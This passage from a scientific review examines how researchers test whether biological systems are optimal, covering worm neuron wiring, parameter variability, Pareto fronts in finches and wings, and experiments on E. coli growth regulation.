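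Comparing a system with fewer alternatives can turn a high rank into an optimum. Buhrman, van der Gulik and colleagues (2013), in *A Realistic Model under which the Genetic Code is Optimal*, used updated values of polar requirement, kept seven amino acids in their natural places, and found no alternative better than the standard code. Fixing the seven assignments alone reduces the number of possible codes from 2.4 × 10¹⁸ to about 6.2 billion. Whether the restriction is reasonable depends on the code's history. If a chemical attraction between amino acids and their codons determined those seven assignments, they are constraints, and codes without them were never available. If selection produced them, the restriction excludes alternatives that selection could have reached. Chemical experiments can help to decide between these possibilities, whereas the code's higher rank is compatible with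 both.

### Neuron positions in a worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a nematode worm about a millimetre long. Its hermaphrodites have 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped most of the connections between them. Long connections need more material and energy than short ones, so selection might favour neuron positions that keep the total low. Two studies published in 2006 tested this hypothesis and appeared to reach opposite conclusions.

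Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006), in *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, calculated the best layout for the 279 neurons outside the pharynx, or feeding organ, of the worm *C. elegans*. They kept the sense organs and muscles in place and varied only the neurons' positions along the body. Of the cost functions they tried, a quadratic one, in which doubling a connection's length quadruples its penalty, gave the layout closest to the real one. Most neurons were near their optimal positions, but some were far from them.

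Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, found that rearranging 277 of the worm's neurons could shorten the total wiring by 48 per cent. They kept every connection and had a computer repeatedly rotate three randomly chosen neurons among their positions. Early in the search, it accepted some changes that lengthened the wiring, which helped it avoid getting stuck in a layout that was only locally best. A simpler search would also have found improvements, because 19 per cent of all possible exchanges between two neurons would have shortened the wiring.

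Both findings can be correct, partly because Chen and colleagues emphasised distance in structure and Kaiser and Hilgetag emphasised distance in performance. For example, a hypothetical worm with 100 neurons might have 90 in the best possible place, using 1 unit of wire each, and 10 that use 10 units each but could use 1. The worm would be close to the optimum in structure, yet moving those 10 neurons would reduce its total wire from 190 units to 100, a saving of 47 per cent.

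The two studies also assumed that different quantities were being minimised. Minimising the sum of squared wire lengths puts a neuron at the mean position of everything it connects to, while minimising total wire length along a line puts it at the median. A neuron connected to points 0, 0.1 and 1.1 millimetres from the head should therefore sit at 0.4 millimetres under the squared measure and at 0.1 under the linear one. At 0.4 it is optimal under the squared measure but uses 1.4 millimetres of wire, compared with a minimum of 1.1.

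The feasible sets differed as well. Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed movement in two dimensions and counted only connections between neurons, so a motor neuron could move away from its muscle at no cost. They argued that this could not explain the whole saving, because fewer than 6 per cent of the worm's connections lead to muscles. Gushchin and Tang (2015), in *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, tested a stricter version by fixing every sensory and motor neuron. Only the 86 interneurons, which mainly connect other neurons, could move. Gushchin and Tang also calculated the average cost of placing the interneurons at random inside the body. Their results give the following scores on the scale from the random average to the optimum:

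| Cost of a connection | Real layout | Best layout | Random average | Score of real layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 663 mm | 430 mm | 955 mm | 56% |
| Length squared | 496 mm² | 180 mm² | 609 mm² | 26% |

Even with the other neurons fixed, the best layout would use 35 per cent less wire than the real one, which uses 31 per cent less than the average random layout. Ahn, Kim and Jeong, in *Wiring cost in the organization of a biological network*, likewise found that the neurons' positions are not random and reduce wiring. The evidence therefore supports economical wiring as one influence on the layout, but not the claim that the layout minimises wiring. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* reports that several nervous systems and computer circuits also use less wire than random layouts but more than the best possible layout.

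Kaiser and Hilgetag's work on macaque monkeys also shows how a random comparison set can hide better options. They sampled random rearrangements of 95 areas of the cerebral cortex, and all of them used at least 14 per cent more wire than the real brain. But a directed search found an arrangement that used 32 per cent less, and 29 per cent of exchanges between two areas shortened the wiring. A random rearrangement moves almost every area at once, so the harm from most of the moves outweighs the benefit of a few. For the same reason, a single exchange may still improve a code that is better than nearly all random codes.

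The result also depends on how detailed the description is. Kaiser and Hilgetag confirmed that the arrangement was optimal when they considered only the 11 areas at the front of the macaque brain that earlier researchers had studied. With 18 areas in that region they found a possible saving of 10 per cent, and with all 95 areas the saving was 32 per cent. A coarse description leaves fewer alternatives, so the real system is more likely to rank first. But a detailed description can include alternatives that are physically unrealistic, such as exchanging a large area with a small one, which would push neighbouring areas out of place. When only areas of nearly equal size could change places, the saving fell to 12.5 per cent.

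### The pattern of deviations

Chen and colleagues suggested that the misplaced neurons had other functions, such as guiding the growth of other neurons' fibres, and changed the cost function to allow for this. The explanation may be right, but a cost function revised to fit the exceptions needs to be tested on other evidence. Pérez-Escudero, Rivera-Alba and de Polavieja (2009), in *Structure of deviations from optimality in biological systems*, instead asked what deviations to expect if the original objective is roughly right. Evolution is partly random but should still be more likely to reach better configurations than worse ones, so the largest deviations should occur where they do the least harm.

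In *Have brains evolved to wiring economy configurations?*, De Polavieja illustrates the rule with two neurons. If the cost is quadratic, moving a neuron a distance x from its optimum adds 2x² to the cost if it has two connections and 4x² if it has four. The neuron with two connections can therefore be about 1.4 times as far from its optimum for the same added cost. In the worm, poorly connected neurons did tend to deviate more. To test whether this could be due to chance, the researchers kept the same deviations but shuffled them among the neurons. Only about one in 100 billion shuffled layouts would have used no more wire than the real one.

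This comparison set is much more demanding than random layouts, because every alternative has deviations of the same sizes as the real worm's. The rule also described *E. coli*, whose reaction rates differed most from the growth-maximising ones where the differences reduced growth least. The rule makes these predictions without additional adjustable parameters.

Errors in the wiring diagram could also produce a similar pattern. Under a quadratic cost, a neuron's calculated optimum is the average position of its partners. One missing partner can shift this average a long way for a neuron with two connections, but hardly at all for one with 50. Neurons with few connections would then seem to deviate more even if every neuron were optimally placed. Repeating the analysis with better wiring diagrams would help separate the explanations, since a pattern caused by missing connections should weaken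 as the data improve.

Deviations from the optimum can also provide information about the objective. In the worm, they pointed to a cost that rises less than proportionally with connection length, whereas Chen and colleagues had found the best match with a quadratic cost. A cost function can account for the optimal positions without accounting for the deviations around them, or the reverse.

### Estimating how strongly performance shapes a system

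The idea that better configurations are more probable can be written as an equation. Let θ be the parameters of a system, such as the positions of its neurons, and let U(θ) be its performance on the proposed objective. The probability of each configuration is then

P(θ) ∝ exp(βU(θ))

When β is zero, every configuration in the feasible set is equally likely. As β increases, better-performing configurations become more likely, and when it is very large, almost all the probability lies at the optimum. In 2021 Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues used this family of distributions to build a statistical test that estimates β from data. Researchers can therefore place a system on a scale from random to optimal instead of having to call it one or the other.

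Suppose a neuron can have three layouts, with performances of 0, 1 and 2. If β is 0, each has a probability of one third. If β is 1, the probabilities are 9, 24 and 67 per cent, and if β is 2, they are 2, 12 and 87 per cent. If researchers examine many animals and find an average performance of 1.58, the value of β that makes their observations most probable is about 1, because that value predicts the same average. They can then compare how probable the observations are with this value and with β = 0. If the difference is small, the data provide little evidence that the objective matters.

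The same calculation works for the worm's deviations. If a neuron with k connections is a distance x from its optimum and U is minus the wiring cost, the best estimate from n neurons is

β = n / (2 × the sum of kx² over all the neurons)

If three neurons with 2, 8 and 18 connections are 6, 3 and 2 units from their optimal positions, each has a kx² (connections times squared distance) of 72, and the estimate of β is about 0.007. If the neuron with 18 connections were 6 units away and the one with 2 connections were 2 units away, the estimate would fall to 0.002. Both cases have the same three distances, but only the first fits the rule that deviations should be largest where they matter least.

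The size of β has no meaning on its own, because it depends on the units of U. Measuring performance in thousandths of a unit would divide β by 1,000 without changing any probability. Researchers can compare objectives by how well each one predicts the data at its best-fitting β, but not by their values of β. A β well above zero does not show that selection acted on the objective being tested, since any quantity closely correlated with the true objective would also give a positive value.

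Bialek writes the same distribution with a "temperature" T = 1/β. He notes that it is the most variable distribution for a given average performance, and so adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average. De Martino and colleagues applied it to single *E. coli* cells by setting the average growth rate to the measured value. *The common message of constraint-based optimization approaches* suggests that cells might fall short of the maximum because steering every cell to the optimum could require too much regulation. It also cites direct evidence of a shortfall from an experiment in which *E. coli* grew faster on some sugars when it made more of one regulatory protein. One better alternative is enough to show that a system is not optimal, provided the alternative was available and is better in the conditions that matter.

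### Why near-optimal systems can vary widely

Two animals of the same species can have very different numbers of ion channels in the same neuron. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) argue that it is often wrong to infer from such variation that nothing has tuned these parameters, because performance may hardly depend on some combinations of them.

Near an optimum, the loss of performance is approximately

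½(λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + … + λ_K a_K²)

Each a is a distance from the optimum along one combination of the K parameters, and the combinations are chosen so that their effects add up. Each λ is a stiffness, like that of a spring holding the combination at its best value. Moving 0.1 units along a combination with a stiffness of 100 causes a loss of 0.5, and so does moving 10 units along one with a stiffness of 0.01. Combinations with very low stiffness are called soft, or flat, directions.

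Bauer and colleagues calculated the stiffnesses for several systems. In a model of the neurons that generate a crab's feeding rhythm, the 20 parameters were the numbers of each kind of ion channel, and the objective was to keep the rhythm's period or timing close to a target. The stiffnesses differed by a factor of about 10¹⁰, so some combinations of parameters could vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same loss. They differed much less, by a factor of ten or more, for the thresholds at which cells in a fruit fly embryo might respond to two proteins that indicate the cells' positions. With a factor of ten, some combinations can vary only about three times as much as others. *When many noisy genes optimize information flow* (2025) found larger tolerances in a model of gene regulation, in which parameters could fluctuate substantially with hardly any loss of information.

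A soft direction usually involves changing many parts at once. If a rhythm depends mainly on the balance between two types of channel, the numbers of both can rise together with little effect, but removing one type could stop the rhythm. Low stiffness in a combination of parts therefore doesn't mean that any one of them is unnecessary.

The exponential distribution shows how much variation is compatible with good performance. On average, each combination of parameters costs 1/(2β) in performance whatever its stiffness, because stiff combinations vary less and soft ones more. Bauer and colleagues combine this with the entropy S, a measure of how widely the parameters vary, to get

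average loss = (KΛ / 4πe) × exp(2S/K)

where Λ is the geometric mean of the stiffnesses and e is about 2.718. Suppose each combination is half as stiff as the one before. Increasing the number of parameters from 10 to 20 while keeping the same variability per parameter, S/K, reduces the average loss by a factor of 16. With 40 parameters, the loss is about 8,000 times smaller than with 10. If all the combinations were equally stiff, doubling the number of parameters would double the loss instead.

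How much a system can vary depends on the problem it solves as well as on how many parameters it has. Bauer and colleagues found many soft directions in an artificial neural network that had learned to classify photographs. When they trained the network on the same photographs with randomly shuffled labels, it still learned to classify them perfectly, but the distribution of stiffnesses changed.

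### Light receptors in regular and random arrays

The clearest example comes from the retina. The facets of an insect's eye and the receptors behind them form an almost perfect lattice, while the receptors in a human eye are much less orderly and their arrangement differs between people. Bauer and colleagues compared a regular array of 1,141 receptors with random arrays that had the same number of receptors in the same area. They used measured statistics of natural scenes to calculate how much information the receptors would capture, assuming that each one responds in proportion to the light it receives, with random noise.

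The regular array always captured the most information, but over a wide range of noise levels a completely random one captured only a few per cent less. The difference was even smaller for random arrays with closely packed receptors. At least in this model, human receptors can be disordered and still capture nearly as much information as possible.

The same disorder in an insect's eye would blur the image, because each receptor's position is tied to the size of its lens. Uneven spacing would make some lenses too narrow and others too wide. In a human eye, one lens serves all the receptors, so moving a receptor does not change the optics.

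This result removes an objection to the claim that human retinas are close to optimal, but it also makes the claim less informative. If random arrays come within a few per cent of the maximum, finding that a real retina does too is no evidence that selection arranged its receptors to capture information. Bauer and colleagues argue that optimisation predicts wide variation wherever variation has little effect on performance. But the same variation would occur if selection had never acted on the receptors' positions, so observing it doesn't show which explanation is right.

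Researchers can learn more from the stiff directions, which are the combinations of parameters that strongly affect performance. If performance has shaped a system, these combinations should vary less between individuals than combinations that hardly matter. In the crab, researchers could count the ion channels in many animals and check whether the counts vary less in the directions calculated to be stiffer. Equally large variation in every direction would count against the proposed objective, even if most of the animals performed well. Parameters that vary much less than the objective requires suggest that another objective or constraint is involved.

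Bialek argues that no optimality principle has much predictive power unless the problem is hard for the organism to solve. Researchers can check how hard the problem is before they study the real system by calculating how well random alternatives perform. Capturing information is easy if only the positions of the receptors behind a single lens can vary. It is harder in a compound eye, where the same objective predicts both the order of the lattice and the width of the lenses.

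## Trade-offs between several objectives

A system that is far from optimal for one objective may still be a good compromise between several. The best wing for gliding over the sea using little energy is not the best one for chasing insects, so a bird that does both cannot have a wing that is ideal for both. Biologists study such compromises with the Pareto front, a concept from economics and engineering, which they can use without knowing how much each objective contributes to fitness.

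### Pareto dominance and weighted sums

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the options that no other feasible option dominates. Suppose a bird could have one of five wings, each with a score for efficiency and a score for agility:

| Wing | Efficiency | Agility | On the front? | Weight on efficiency that makes it the best |
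|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Yes | Above 0.71 |
| B | 8 | 6 | Yes | 0.36 to 0.71 |
| C | 5 | 7 | Yes | None |
| D | 1 | 10 | Yes | Below 0.36 |
| E | 4 | 6 | No | None |

Wing B dominates E, because it is equally agile and more efficient. None of the other four dominates another.

Doncieux and colleagues contrast this approach with a weighted sum, which requires deciding in advance how important each objective is. If efficiency has a weight of w and agility a weight of 1 − w, wing C scores 5w + 7(1 − w). It beats B only if w is below 1/4, and beats D only if w is above 3/7, so no weighting makes it the best. On a graph of the two scores, C lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from B to D, and maximising a weighted sum never selects such points.

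C could still be the best wing in nature, because fitness need not be a weighted sum. If birds with an agility below 7 caught no prey, C would be the most efficient wing that let a bird survive. *Evolutionary Tradeoffs between Economy and Effectiveness in Biological Homeostasis Systems* points out that researchers can calculate the front without knowing the exact shape of the fitness function, as long as fitness rises with each performance.

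Comparing real behaviour with a front therefore tests every such combination of two objectives at once. Nobody knows how a hawk weighs time against energy, but a feasible flight that took less time and less energy than the real ones would rule out every combination of the two. The real flights took more time than the quickest flight and more energy than the one that used the least, but that isn't enough to rule out every combination, because any compromise between time and energy would do the same.

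Vrugt and colleagues (2007) applied the idea to migrating birds in *Pareto front analysis of flight time and energy use in long distance bird migration*. Suppose a 1,000-kilometre flight takes 25 hours and 1,300 kilojoules at 40 kilometres per hour, 20 hours and 1,200 kilojoules at 50, and 17 hours and 1,300 kilojoules at 60. The slowest speed is dominated, so a bird that chose it could not be minimising any combination of time and energy. The other two speeds are on the front. A bird flying at 60 might care a lot about time or only a little, and its position on the front would not show whether selection had acted on time or energy.

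### Lines, triangles and specialists

Researchers often do not know which tasks an organ has to perform. Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues (2012) argued in *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* that the tasks leave a recognisable pattern in the traits.

An organism can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its traits, such as the length and depth of its beak. Suppose the best form for one task is at (0, 0) and the best form for another is at (10, 0). A form at (4, 3) is 5 units from the first and about 6.7 from the second. The form at (4, 0), on the line between the two best forms, is 4 and 6 units away. If performance at each task falls with distance from that task's best form, the form at (4, 0) is better at both tasks than the form at (4, 3).

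The same argument rules out every form off the line. No form on the line dominates another, because moving closer to one end means moving away from the other. The front is therefore the line between the two specialists, however many traits the researchers measure. For three tasks it is a triangle, and for four a tetrahedron. In general it is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and its corners are the specialists.

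The proof has two parts. If a form lies outside the polytope, there is a flat surface with the form on one side and all the corners on the other. A small step straight towards that surface brings the form closer to every corner, so something dominates it. If a form x lies inside, it is a weighted average of the corners a₁, a₂ and so on, with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on that add up to one. For any other form y,

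θ₁|y − a₁|² + θ₂|y − a₂|² + … = θ₁|x − a₁|² + θ₂|x − a₂|² + … + |y − x|²

The average squared distance to the corners is larger for y than for x, so y is further than x from at least one corner and cannot dominate x.

A form's position depends on how much each task contributes to fitness in its habitat and on how steeply performance falls with distance from each corner. A form halfway along a line may therefore come from a habitat where one task matters more than the other.

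Organisms need not fill the whole polytope. Suppose fitness is the average of the performances at two tasks, and performance at each task follows a bell curve around the best form for that task. If the best forms are one standard deviation apart, a generalist halfway between them does each task 88 per cent as well as the specialist. A specialist scores 100 per cent at its own task and 61 per cent at the other, an average of 80, so the generalist is fitter. If the best forms are four standard deviations apart, the generalist scores only 14 per cent at each task, while a specialist averages 50. Selection would then leave the middle of the line between the best forms empty. If fitness were the product of the two performances, the generalist would be fitter in both cases.

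Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, list six assumptions behind the prediction of a polytope:

- How well a form performs a task does not depend on the environment.
- Fitness rises with performance at each task.
- Each task has a single best form.
- Performance falls with distance from that form.
- The organisms have evolved to the optimum for their own environments.
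- The sample covers a wide enough range of environments.

The measure of distance may also differ between tasks, for example if beak depth matters more for cracking seeds than for probing flowers. The edges of the front then curve. When Shoval and colleagues tried 100,000 random pairs of distance measures, the curves typically departed from a straight line by about 7 per cent, and by 21 per cent when they allowed more extreme measures. Sheftel, Shoval and colleagues (2013), in *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*, also found mild curves for a broader class of performance functions, except those far more sensitive to some combinations of traits than to others.

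### Reading tasks from the corners

One of the data sets that Shoval and colleagues analysed covers six species of Darwin's ground finches. Each point is the average for one species on one island, based on five measurements of the wing, leg and beak. Two combinations of these measurements account for 99 per cent of the variation. One mostly represents body size (92.6 per cent) and the other beak shape (6.4 per cent).

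Plotted on these two axes, the finches roughly fill a triangle. The smallest triangle that encloses them has only 1.07 times the area of the data's outline, where a ratio of 1 would be a perfect fit. The researchers also generated 10,000 random data sets with the same spread of values on each axis but no relationship between the axes. None of them fitted a triangle as well.

To infer the tasks, researchers look at what the organisms nearest each corner do. The large ground finch eats large, hard seeds, the small ground finch eats small, soft ones, and the cactus finch probes for nectar and insects. Species nearer the middle, such as the medium ground finch, have mixed diets, as the theory predicts. Ornithologists already knew these diets, so the finch example is mainly a check on the method.

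The number of corners can be misleading. If beaks face a trade-off between two diets and feet face a separate one between walking and grasping, the combined data should form a quadrilateral whose four corners represent two pairs of tasks. Researchers can also miss a corner if they measure only some of the relevant traits.

The same group later developed ParTI (Pareto task inference), a program that fits a polytope and then searches for features that are unusually common near each corner. It can suggest tasks that nobody had proposed. In *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*, Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2021) describe an example from tumour research in which fibroblasts, which normally build connective tissue, had an unexpected pattern of gene activity near one corner. The pattern suggested that these cells present antigens, the molecular fragments that immune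 cells recognise, and new experiments confirmed that they make the protein complex needed for this. The result is good evidence for the cells' function, but it does not show that they lie on a Pareto front, a limitation that Sun and Zhang argue applies to such checks in general.

### False triangles

Triangles can arise without any trade-off. Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space"*, objected that the statistical tests treated the data points as independent. Finches of the same species resemble each other across islands because they share recent ancestors, so the six species provide at most six independent points.

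Shoval and colleagues responded the same year with new tests and maintained that the data supported their predictions. For the finches, they shuffled the five original measurements and found that the shuffled data lay farther from a plane than the real data. Sun and Zhang replied that almost any biological data would pass this test, because traits are usually correlated. For instance, larger finches have larger wings, legs and beaks, which is enough to bring the data close to a line.

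Sun and Zhang also measured how often ParTI finds a front where none exists. They simulated 100 traits evolving without selection along the family tree of 100 species. ParTI found a statistically significant polytope in 75 of 100 simulations, but in none when all the species were equally related. Close relatives have similar traits because they have had little time to diverge, so a tree with three main branches can produce three clusters that form a triangle. In 72 of the 75 false cases, every corner also had its own distinctive features, although these too had evolved without selection. A plausible task at each corner is therefore weak evidence for a front.

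Choices in data processing caused similar errors. For random data from unrelated individuals, ParTI gave a false positive 4 per cent of the time. When Sun and Zhang tried ten cut-offs for excluding traits, running 40 analyses per data set, at least one analysis was significant in 81 per cent of data sets. This is about the rate expected from 40 independent tests, each with a 4 per cent chance of a false positive.

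Mikami and Iwasaki (2021), in *The flipping t-ratio test*, developed a test that accounts for shared ancestry. They found no significant front in the finches, the shells of extinct ammonites or the body mass and lifespan of mammals. The lifespan data came from *The Mass-Longevity Triangle* (Szekely, Korem and colleagues, 2015), which described 2,105 warm-blooded species as forming a triangle with bats, shrews and whales at its corners.

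Adler and colleagues rejected both critiques. They showed that Mikami and Iwasaki's test generates unrealistic comparison data for the ammonites, with triangles averaging 13 times the area of the real one. Their own test swaps traits only between sibling species, which largely preserves the effect of ancestry. By this test, the triangles remained significant for the ammonites (P = 0.012) and for lifespan (P = 0.024). They also said that published studies had checked whether results held under different processing choices.

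The ammonites provide the best evidence in this dispute. One mass extinction left only five genera in the data and another left two, and each time their descendants spread out to fill much the same triangle. Sun and Zhang accept this as a valid argument against shared ancestry as the cause, though few other groups have a fossil record that allows it. The pattern could also reflect a permanent limit on the kinds of shell that ammonites could grow. The finches remain a weak case because the sample has only six species, which a better shuffling method doesn't change.

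A disagreement about yeast shows how hard it is to find data on which the method ought to fail. Sun and Zhang found a triangle in the gene activity of 1,484 strains, each missing one gene and with no chance to have adapted to its loss. They found almost the same triangle in repeated measurements of normal yeast, and attributed it partly to irregularities in the measurements. Adler and colleagues suggested that the repeats had grown in slightly different conditions, to which normal yeast responds adaptively. They found no triangle in the 703 strains that clearly differed from normal yeast. Their explanation is possible, but it needs separate evidence about the growth conditions, since a similar explanation could be used to dismiss many other false positives. Researchers still use the method, and *ParTIpy* (2026) presents new software for it.

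### Bacterial metabolism near a three-objective front

Researchers who can calculate performance do not have to rely on the shape of a cloud of data. Shoval and colleagues point out that measuring performance could refute a proposed front, for example if an intermediate form does a task better than the supposed specialist.

The earlier comparison of objectives for *E. coli* found none that was best in every condition. In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012) asked whether the bacteria might stay near one front and move along it as conditions change. They compared 54 objectives with 44 sets of measured reaction rates and found five that matched the data under some conditions. They then used flux balance analysis to calculate the front for every pair and every group of three.

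No pair of objectives could account for all the measurements. The best set of three was maximising ATP yield, maximising biomass yield and minimising the sum of all reaction rates, which roughly represents the enzymes a cell needs. On axes running from 0 to 1, all 44 measured sets of rates lay within 0.025 of the Pareto front for these objectives, much closer than random sets of feasible rates. Cultures with plentiful glucose clustered in one region, while those with scarce glucose were spread out according to their growth rate. An apparent change of objective could therefore be a change of position on the same front.

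Because the researchers chose the three objectives to fit *E. coli*, other species provide a better test. Eight other kinds of bacteria also lay close to their own fronts for the same objectives. In one species, *Bacillus subtilis*, mutants with strongly altered metabolism lay significantly further from the front, so the measure can distinguish normal cells from disrupted ones.

The normal cells were still slightly below the front. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues proposed that this makes it easier to switch between foods. They calculated that cells exactly on the front would have to change their reaction rates more when conditions changed. Their proposal explains a shortfall by adding another objective, but they also tested it on *E. coli* that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. The population had split into fast and slow switchers. As predicted, the fast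 switchers needed smaller changes in reaction rates than their ancestor to move between the two foods.

### Possible and actual wings

Two recent studies calculated the performance of both real wing shapes and shapes that do not exist in nature. Both started with the outlines of real wings, used the main patterns of variation to generate a grid of possible shapes, and scored each one on several measures of flight. They then found the Pareto front, removed it, found the front of the remaining shapes, and so on. In the table of five wings above, A to D would form the first front and E the second.

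In *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization*, Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues (2025) studied 298 forewings of wasps, bees, ants and sawflies. They generated 494 wing shapes, of which 437 were geometrically possible, and scored them for low drag, high lift and resistance to breaking. The shapes that best balanced these goals had large, rounded tips. The real wings clustered elsewhere, in a region of moderate performance, and the team concluded that real wings are not optimised for flight.

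This result is stronger than a poor match with one weighted sum, because wings on the front would have scored well whatever the relative importance of the three measures. But it depends on how well those measures represent flight. The breakage calculation treats a wing as a uniform sheet, whereas real wings have stiffening veins. The study also left out the hindwings, which are coupled to the forewings in flight. Including the veins or the hindwings could change which shapes are on the front.

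Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, placed 1,139 kinds of bird on similar performance maps. They used four measures, including agility and wing slenderness, and proposed which combination should matter for each of seven flight styles. Birds that hunt insects in the air came close to the front for their combination, with an average shortfall of about 0.10 on a scale where 0 is optimal. Hovering and diving birds also did well. Soaring seabirds had a shortfall of about 0.40 for their combination, and even the southern royal albatross, which had the most slender wing in the sample, was far from the most efficient shape. Many birds, mainly songbirds, were suboptimal on every measure and combination tested.

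Grouping the birds by flight style makes the results more informative. The insect study tested a single set of objectives for all its species, so its poor match could mean that selection on wing shape is weak or that the measures are wrong. In the birds, the same kind of model matches some flight styles well and others poorly, which suggests that agile flight constrains the wing's outline more than low-energy flight does. However, the outline is only one aspect of a wing. All the shapes in the bird study had the same length, and other researchers have proposed that the wing's range of motion matters more than its shape.

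### How many objectives are too many?

Adding an objective can remove a form from the front only if another form has exactly the same scores on all the existing objectives. Otherwise, every rival is worse on at least one of them, and a new objective cannot change that. With enough objectives, almost anything is Pareto-optimal. Suppose 100 possible forms have random, unrelated scores on each objective. The average number on the front is then:

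| Objectives | Forms on the front, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

Finding a real organism on the Pareto front is fairly surprising with two objectives but expected with ten, so it is weaker evidence for the model when there are more objectives. This problem is smaller if the objectives favour similar forms and larger if they conflict. A researcher can also guarantee that the organism lies on the front by adding a single objective that gives its existing form the highest score.

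For *E. coli*, some of the improvement from two objectives to three was therefore to be expected. But in the wing studies, real organisms can still be far from the front even with three objectives. Shoval and colleagues argue that usually only a few tasks affect fitness enough to shape a front visibly, which would explain why they found lines and triangles. Their argument is a reason to start with few objectives, but it cannot show that an organism has few tasks.

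Researchers can choose the objectives in advance, calculate what share of the possible forms would be on or near the front, and predict where on the front each species should be. An extra objective is more credible if it explains which species deviate from the front. For example, Walters and colleagues suggest that some birds' wings are not optimal for flight because they also serve as signals. If so, species that display with their wings should be further from the optimum for flight than close relatives that do not.

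## Experiments that test an inferred objective

Birds that display with their wings differ from their closest relatives in many other ways, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of display on wing shape. Comparisons between individuals have the same weakness. Suppose a bird with a rich territory does best with 10 eggs, a bird with a poor territory does best with 6, and each lays its best number. The bird with 10 eggs also has more food, so it may be more likely to survive the winter. An observer who saw that birds with larger clutches survived better might conclude that most birds lay too few eggs. If the observer added two eggs to each nest, however, both birds would do worse.

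This reversal occurs in real data. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival*, combined 58 estimates from experiments that changed the number of young in birds' nests with 20 estimates from natural variation. Each egg or chick that experimenters added lowered a parent's odds of surviving the year by about 5 per cent, whereas each extra egg that birds laid naturally was associated with odds about 8 per cent higher. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was highly significant.

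An experimenter who changes a trait can also measure how well the alternatives perform. Someone who only fits a model to observations sees just the option an animal takes, and has to calculate how well the others would do.

### Changing a regulator in *E. coli*

In *E. coli*, a small molecule called cAMP activates a protein, CRP, that controls hundreds of genes, including many for enzymes that take up and break down food. When carbon builds up inside the cell, cAMP falls and the cell makes fewer of these enzymes. Across different foods, growth rate falls roughly in a straight line as CRP activity rises. Theorists had explained this line as the result of the cell dividing a limited amount of protein in the best way between the enzymes that supply carbon and the ribosomes that use it to build new cells.

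In *Optimality and sub-optimality in a bacterial growth law*, Towbin, Korem and colleagues (2017) tested this by deleting the genes for making and degrading cAMP, which broke the feedback. They then supplied cAMP at ten concentrations and measured growth at each one. If the natural cAMP level is optimal, normal bacteria should grow as fast as the altered bacteria do at their best concentration.

On lactose, the two growth rates were within 3 per cent of each other. When the researchers partly blocked lactose uptake, the level of CRP activity that gave the fastest growth rose, and normal cells raised their own activity to match. Growth was also within 5 per cent of the optimum on maltose, arabinose, sorbitol and glucose. But on pyruvate, glycerol and galactose, the bacteria could grow 20 to 100 per cent faster with less CRP activity. All eight foods fit the same straight line, so judging by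 the line alone, the bacteria would have seemed optimal on all of them.

A simple model explains how one feedback rule can succeed on some foods and fail on others. Let C be the share of protein devoted to carbon uptake, 1 − C the share devoted to ribosomes, x the amount of carbon inside the cell, and β the quality of the food. In suitable units,

growth = (1 − C) × x/(1 + x)

uptake = βC × 1/(1 + x)

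because ribosomes work faster when carbon is plentiful and uptake slows down. In a steady state the two rates are equal, so x = βC/(1 − C). Putting this into the first equation gives

growth = βC(1 − C)/(1 − C + βC)

which is highest when C = 1/(1 + √β). At that point x = √β, so the best share is also

C = 1/(1 + x)

A cell that sets C by this rule grows as fast as possible on any food, even though it measures only its internal carbon, not β. The rule works only if the ribosomes, the uptake enzymes and cAMP respond to carbon over the same range, and the amount of uptake enzyme is proportional to C. For example, if a cell always makes some extra enzyme, so that uptake is β(C + 0.5)/(1 + x), the rule gives C = 0.4 when β = 1, but growth is fastest at C = 0.25.

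Glycerol and pyruvate fit this explanation, since the bacteria can grow on them without any cAMP. For galactose, enzyme production peaks at an intermediate level of cAMP, which also breaks the proportionality. Towbin and colleagues then used the model to choose genetic changes that would alter whether the natural setting was optimal. When they gave bacteria an extra set of sorbitol genes outside CRP's control, the natural setting was no longer optimal on sorbitol. Deleting a repressor of the galactose genes made the natural setting optimal on galactose. These results are strong evidence for the mechanism, because the model predicted the effect of each change.

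The results do not show why the bacteria have kept the poorer settings. Towbin and colleagues suggest that the galactose circuit switches on faster, which could help when food changes often, and that a constant supply of pyruvate enzymes lets cells use pyruvate alongside other foods. They found some support for the second idea, since adding pyruvate sped up growth on lactose while adding sorbitol did not. The experiment therefore rules out the idea that the bacteria maximise growth on each food separately, but they could still be close to the best compromise for a changing mixture of foods.

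A related experiment found an error in the opposite direction. Glucose is usually one of the best foods for *E. coli*, but *Glucose becomes one of the worst carbon sources for E.coli* reports that this changes when the bacteria have only a poor source of nitrogen. The cells then make too little cAMP, and raising it speeds up growth. The researchers saw no noticeable harm to the cells' survival under stress or to their final yield, which makes it less likely that the cells grow slowly in exchange for either benefit.

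### How much protein a cell needs

Making protein uses resources, so a cell that maximises its growth rate might be expected to make just enough of each essential protein. Choi, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Protein overabundance is driven by growth robustness*, tested this in *Acinetobacter baylyi*, a bacterium that readily takes up DNA. They replaced an essential gene with a gene for antibiotic resistance. The cell could then make no more of the essential protein, so each division halved the amount per cell. A cell with just enough would stop growing almost at once, but one with a 32-fold surplus could divide five times before running short.

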